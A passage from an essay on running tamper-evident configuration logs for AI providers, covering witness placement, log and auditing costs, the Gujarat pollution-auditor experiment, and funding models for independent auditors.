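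Whether to spread witnesses widely or keep them near strong courts depends on whether coercion or bribery is the greater danger. An appeals court ruling on whether a government may compel a false signature would help settle this, as would the British tribunal's decision on the limits of a notice. If the courts ruled out secret signing orders in a country with effective fraud laws, a provider could safely place more witnesses there. Until then, a provider could ask lawyers in each witness's country whether a court there could secretly order a false cosignature and whether it would enforce an arbitration award against the witness. The best locations are those where a court could not secretly order a false cosignature but would enforce the award.

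## What each arrangement costs and who pays

Running a public log used to be expensive, but it is now much cheaper, and computers are a minor cost under all six arrangements. People cost far more. If a provider takes legal advice in every witness's country, it could easily spend more on lawyers than the witnesses spend on computers. Who pays the people running and witnessing the log can also affect what they report.

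### Why certificate logs became cheap

In 2025 Let's Encrypt's yearly cloud bill for its older certificate logs was "approaching seven figures", according to Aas. Geomys runs a log of the newer design for about $10,000 a year. It bought a refurbished server with new disks for £5,250 and pays £500 a month for technical support and space in a London data centre, according to Valsorda's *The Tuscolo Static CT log* (2025). The stated total is £7,760 a year, which implies that the hardware cost is spread over about three years.

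The comparison makes Geomys look a little cheaper than it should, because Let's Encrypt's bill covered several logs on rented machines and Geomys's breakdown includes no pay for its own staff. McPherrin expected Let's Encrypt's new logs to cost more than Geomys's but far less than the old ones. Much of the saving comes from a change in how a log stores and publishes its entries.

Older logs keep their entries in a relational database, which assembles an answer to each request. One monitor might ask for entries 5,000 to 5,700, and another for the inclusion proof of a single certificate. Few requests are the same, so the server can seldom reuse an answer. Cloudflare describes databases of 5 to 10 terabytes that had to serve tens of millions of requests a day. At Let's Encrypt, monitors that tried to read a whole log sometimes overloaded the database, and one test log failed when its database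 reached its maximum size.

Newer logs publish files called tiles, each with 256 entries or 256 hashes from one level of the Merkle tree. A log only grows, so a full tile never changes, and any web server or cache can serve copies of it. Monitors download the tiles they need and compute the proofs themselves. The log's machine only has to add entries and sign checkpoints.

Valsorda writes in *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log* that an operator needs one server with four processor cores and 2 gigabytes of error-correcting memory, 1 to 3 terabytes of storage, and a connection that can send a gigabit per second. The error-correcting memory matters because a single flipped bit can end a log, as happened to DigiCert. One person working office hours can probably meet the web's 99% uptime target.

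An operator can't safely restore a log from yesterday's backup, because the restored copy would lack entries the operator had already signed for, and its next checkpoint could contradict the ones that witnesses hold. The operator therefore has to keep the data on several disks at once and never lose the latest state.

### The size of a configuration log

Suppose a busy AI provider makes 50 changes a day, and each entry takes up a kilobyte. Both figures are at least double those in the earlier examples.

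```
50 entries × 365 days  =  18,250 entries a year
18,250 × 1 kilobyte    ≈  18 megabytes a year
```

A year's log would be about the size of a few phone photographs and would fill 72 tiles of entries and about as many tiles of hashes. Geomys's certificate log took up 314 gibibytes in June 2026, and the provider would need roughly 18,000 years to log as much. Downloads would add little to the cost. If a thousand monitors each downloaded the whole year's log every day, they would use less than 2 megabits per second on average, while Geomys's log sends 400 to 800.

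A witness needs even less. Debian's manual page *litewitness* (2025) describes one witness program, which uses a small database file and a signing key held in a separate program. IPng Networks has tested its staging witness at 600 requests per second, according to its Certificate Transparency page. If 20 AI providers each requested a cosignature every minute, they would send 28,800 requests a day, which a witness working at that speed could handle in 48 seconds. Geomys runs its staging witness on the same server as its logs and didn't buy a separate machine for it.

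Uptime is harder to compare. Let's Encrypt's *Introducing Sunlight, a CT implementation built for scalability, ease of operation* explains that a single server is good enough for a log of web certificates because certificate authorities switch to another log when one is down. A provider with only one log can't switch, so an outage could delay an urgent fix. A single log therefore needs spare machines and someone on call at night, and the on-call staff cost much more than the machines.

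### Where the money goes

Storing 18 megabytes in the cloud costs less than a cent a year. The larger costs are protecting the signing key, paying staff, responding to failures and reading the entries.

Key protection can be cheap or expensive. IPng's notes on its Certificate Transparency operations describe keeping keys on an encrypted disk volume that opens with a passphrase. This protects the keys if someone steals the machine, but not if an intruder breaks in while it is running. Special hardware that never releases the key costs from several hundred dollars for a small device to more than $10,000 a year for a rented cloud module. The operator also needs at least two trusted people who can use the key, a written procedure, and a plan for replacing the key after a theft.

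A log failure takes up staff time even when the hardware works. IPng had to retire one of its logs for certificates expiring in 2026 because of a bug in the log software, which Google wrote. After a failure like this, the operator has to work out what happened, tell everyone who relies on the log, and set up a replacement.

Reading the log is the largest cost. At ten minutes an entry, an auditor would need 380 working days to read all 18,250 entries. If 1,000 of them change the main product's prompt or filters, an auditor who read only those and a tenth of the rest would read 2,725 entries in about 57 days.

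Published reviews suggest that this is a realistic amount of work to buy. Trail of Bits and NCC Group's reviews of WhatsApp's Private Processing took about 175 person-days combined. At $2,000 a day for an outside specialist, which is an assumption and not either firm's price, the two reviews would cost $350,000. That would pay for Geomys's log for more than 30 years. Apollo Research's placement of six people at OpenAI for four months is larger, at about 500 person-days if they all work full time, or $1 million at the same rate.

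The next table compares the arrangements for one provider. It assumes that an engineer costs $1,000 a day and that:

- a log takes $10,000 of equipment and 40 days of an engineer's time a year, or $50,000
- a witness takes $1,000 of equipment and 10 days, or $11,000
- night and weekend cover adds $100,000 for an operator that doesn't already have it

| Arrangement | Yearly cost | What it includes |
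|---|---|---|
| Provider alone | $50,000 | One log, covered at night by engineers the provider already has on call |
| Provider with outside witnesses | $94,000 | The same log and four witnesses |
| One outside company | $150,000 | One log with night cover, before the company's profit |
| Several independent operators | $200,000 | Four logs that cover for one another's outages |
| Regulator | $150,000 | One log with night cover, before any inspections |
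| Escrowed log | $147,000 on top of one of the others | Three key holders at the price of witnesses, and 57 days of reading |

These figures are rough guesses, and a provider could halve or double most of them. They also leave out the engineering work to make serving machines refuse unlogged configurations, which could well cost more than everything in the table combined.

The cost ranking changes when providers share logs. Four logs could easily serve 20 AI providers at $10,000 per provider, and a regulator's log would cost each provider $7,500. The arrangement that is most expensive for a single provider then becomes cheaper than keeping a log alone. Even without sharing, the difference between the cheapest and most expensive logs is about the price of 75 days of expert reading. Cost is therefore a poor reason to choose one log operator over another, and a provider that saves money on the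 log should spend it on auditors.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Spending more on auditors helps only if they report what they find. The best evidence on this comes from factories in Gujarat, India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

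Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But many auditors probably never took all the readings, because plants paid on average about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly.

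The experiment covered 473 plants in and around the state's two largest cities. A random 240 kept the old system, and the other 233 got a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central pool of money, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds of such a back-check but not the dates.
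4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old system. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with an independent measurement in both groups.

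| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checkers' particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a harmful form of air pollution. The back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system still reported too many readings just below the limit, but far fewer than under the old one.

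Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A later research summary by Duflo and colleagues puts the reduction at 28% and reports that Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. This is probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders.

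### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. A higher fee without back-checks would let an auditor pocket the difference, and back-checks do little if plants can still pick a lenient auditor. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests it had an effect of its own, but that comparison was not randomised. They also warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

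The closest parallel in AI is an auditor who checks whether a deposit matches its commitment and whether the servers are running what the log records. Each check has a right answer, as a pollution reading does, so a second team can verify it. An AI version could assign every provider an auditor from a common list, pay a fixed fee that covers all the work, and have another team repeat a fifth of the checks. The repeat visits should be unannounced. Gujarat's plants knew the dates of their audits and could run cleaner on the day, and a provider could similarly load the approved prompt for an inspection it knew was coming.

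The result is less informative about matters of judgement, such as whether "Shorter answers to medical questions" is a misleading description. Paying auditors to agree with a back-checker on those could teach them to guess the back-checker's opinion. Tying pay to anything but the yes-or-no checks would be a mistake.

It also applies less to witnesses, because a witness that signs two conflicting histories creates evidence against itself, while a pollution auditor could alter a reading slightly without leaving proof. A provider could still pay for a false signature, but the witness would be taking a bigger risk than the auditor.

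Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the study and 34 in the second, but only a handful of organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI systems, and some already work with the companies they would be auditing. Removing everyone with a conflict of interest might leave only one candidate for a random draw. Auditors also need time to learn how an AI system works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields, so a draw every two or three years may suit AI better than one every year. Gujarat's regulator could also shut a plant down, and an accurate audit of an AI provider will change much less if nobody can act on it.

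### Gifts and volunteers

Much of today's certificate logging depends on voluntary support. Valsorda was paying for Geomys's log out of pocket, partly to show how cheap it could be, and hoped that a generous certificate authority or browser maker would fund a second one. Google's Chrome team supported the development of the software that Geomys's log runs, and Amazon Web Services supports Let's Encrypt's logs. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* asks readers for sponsorship and donations.

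An advantage of gifts is that a donor with no stake in the results has no reason to influence them. But the donor can withdraw at any time. Valsorda advises new operators to plan for at least three years, and IPng promises to support its witnesses for about as long, but a patient who sues over a chatbot's advice may need the log for much longer.

Volunteers also promise only their best efforts. IPng monitors its witnesses on that basis. According to Transparency.dev, Google's TrustFabric team does the same for its staging witness, and nobody is paged when there is a fault. IPng's logs and witnesses depend on three people. If its log server restarts while everyone who knows the passphrase is on holiday, the log can't sign anything until one of them gets back.

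When money or capacity runs short, readers may suffer first. *Stricter rate limits enabled on Sabre and Mammoth log shards* (2025) discusses an operator's limits on how fast monitors could read two logs. One participant wanted the operator to limit new submissions instead, arguing that a log nobody can monitor properly is worse than no log because it gives false assurance.

Geomys had a milder version of the dispute. It slowed down readers who didn't give a contact address, and Andrew Ayer objected that Chrome's policy forbids conditions on reading a log. Geomys dropped another limit that Ayer had criticised but wanted to keep this one. A configuration log is so small that its operator could hardly use cost to justify limiting readers, and a contract should forbid any limit that stops a monitor from keeping up.

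### Fees, levies and taxes

A provider can pay its witnesses and auditors itself, as Meta pays for outside reviews. This is the quickest way to start and the closest to Gujarat's old system. Paying in advance removes some of the pressure on them, because the provider can't withhold the fee after a bad report. New York's attorney general reached a similar agreement with credit rating agencies in 2008. But the auditor will still want next year's contract. A longer contract that the provider can't cancel helps more, and a provider could afford one for a witness, which would cost $110,000 over ten years on the earlier assumptions.

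With a levy, providers pay into a shared pool, so none of them pays its own auditor directly. Suppose 20 providers share four logs, four witnesses and three key holders, and auditors spend 57 days on each provider, plus another fifth of that for back-checks. The total is about $3 million a year, or $150,000 each. Equal shares would be hard on a small company, so the levy should probably rise with revenue. Providers will fight over the formula, as the exchanges and brokers did over the Consolidated Audit Trail. The pool also needs a board that the largest payers can't control, or they will use it to regain their influence over the auditors.

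A public budget makes auditors independent of the companies but dependent on politicians. A legislature can cut their funding after an embarrassing finding, and taxpayers may ask why they should pay to check some of the world's richest companies. A statutory levy on the companies that goes straight into the pool avoids both problems, provided legislators don't have to approve the spending every year.

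The best mix of funding probably depends on the job. Witnesses cost so little that universities and charities could run them on donations, as long as someone pays several years in advance. For auditors, the Gujarat result is a strong reason to prefer a levy. Until a law creates one, a few providers could set up a pool by contract, pay three years of funding up front, and give up the right to choose their auditor and any refund if they leave.
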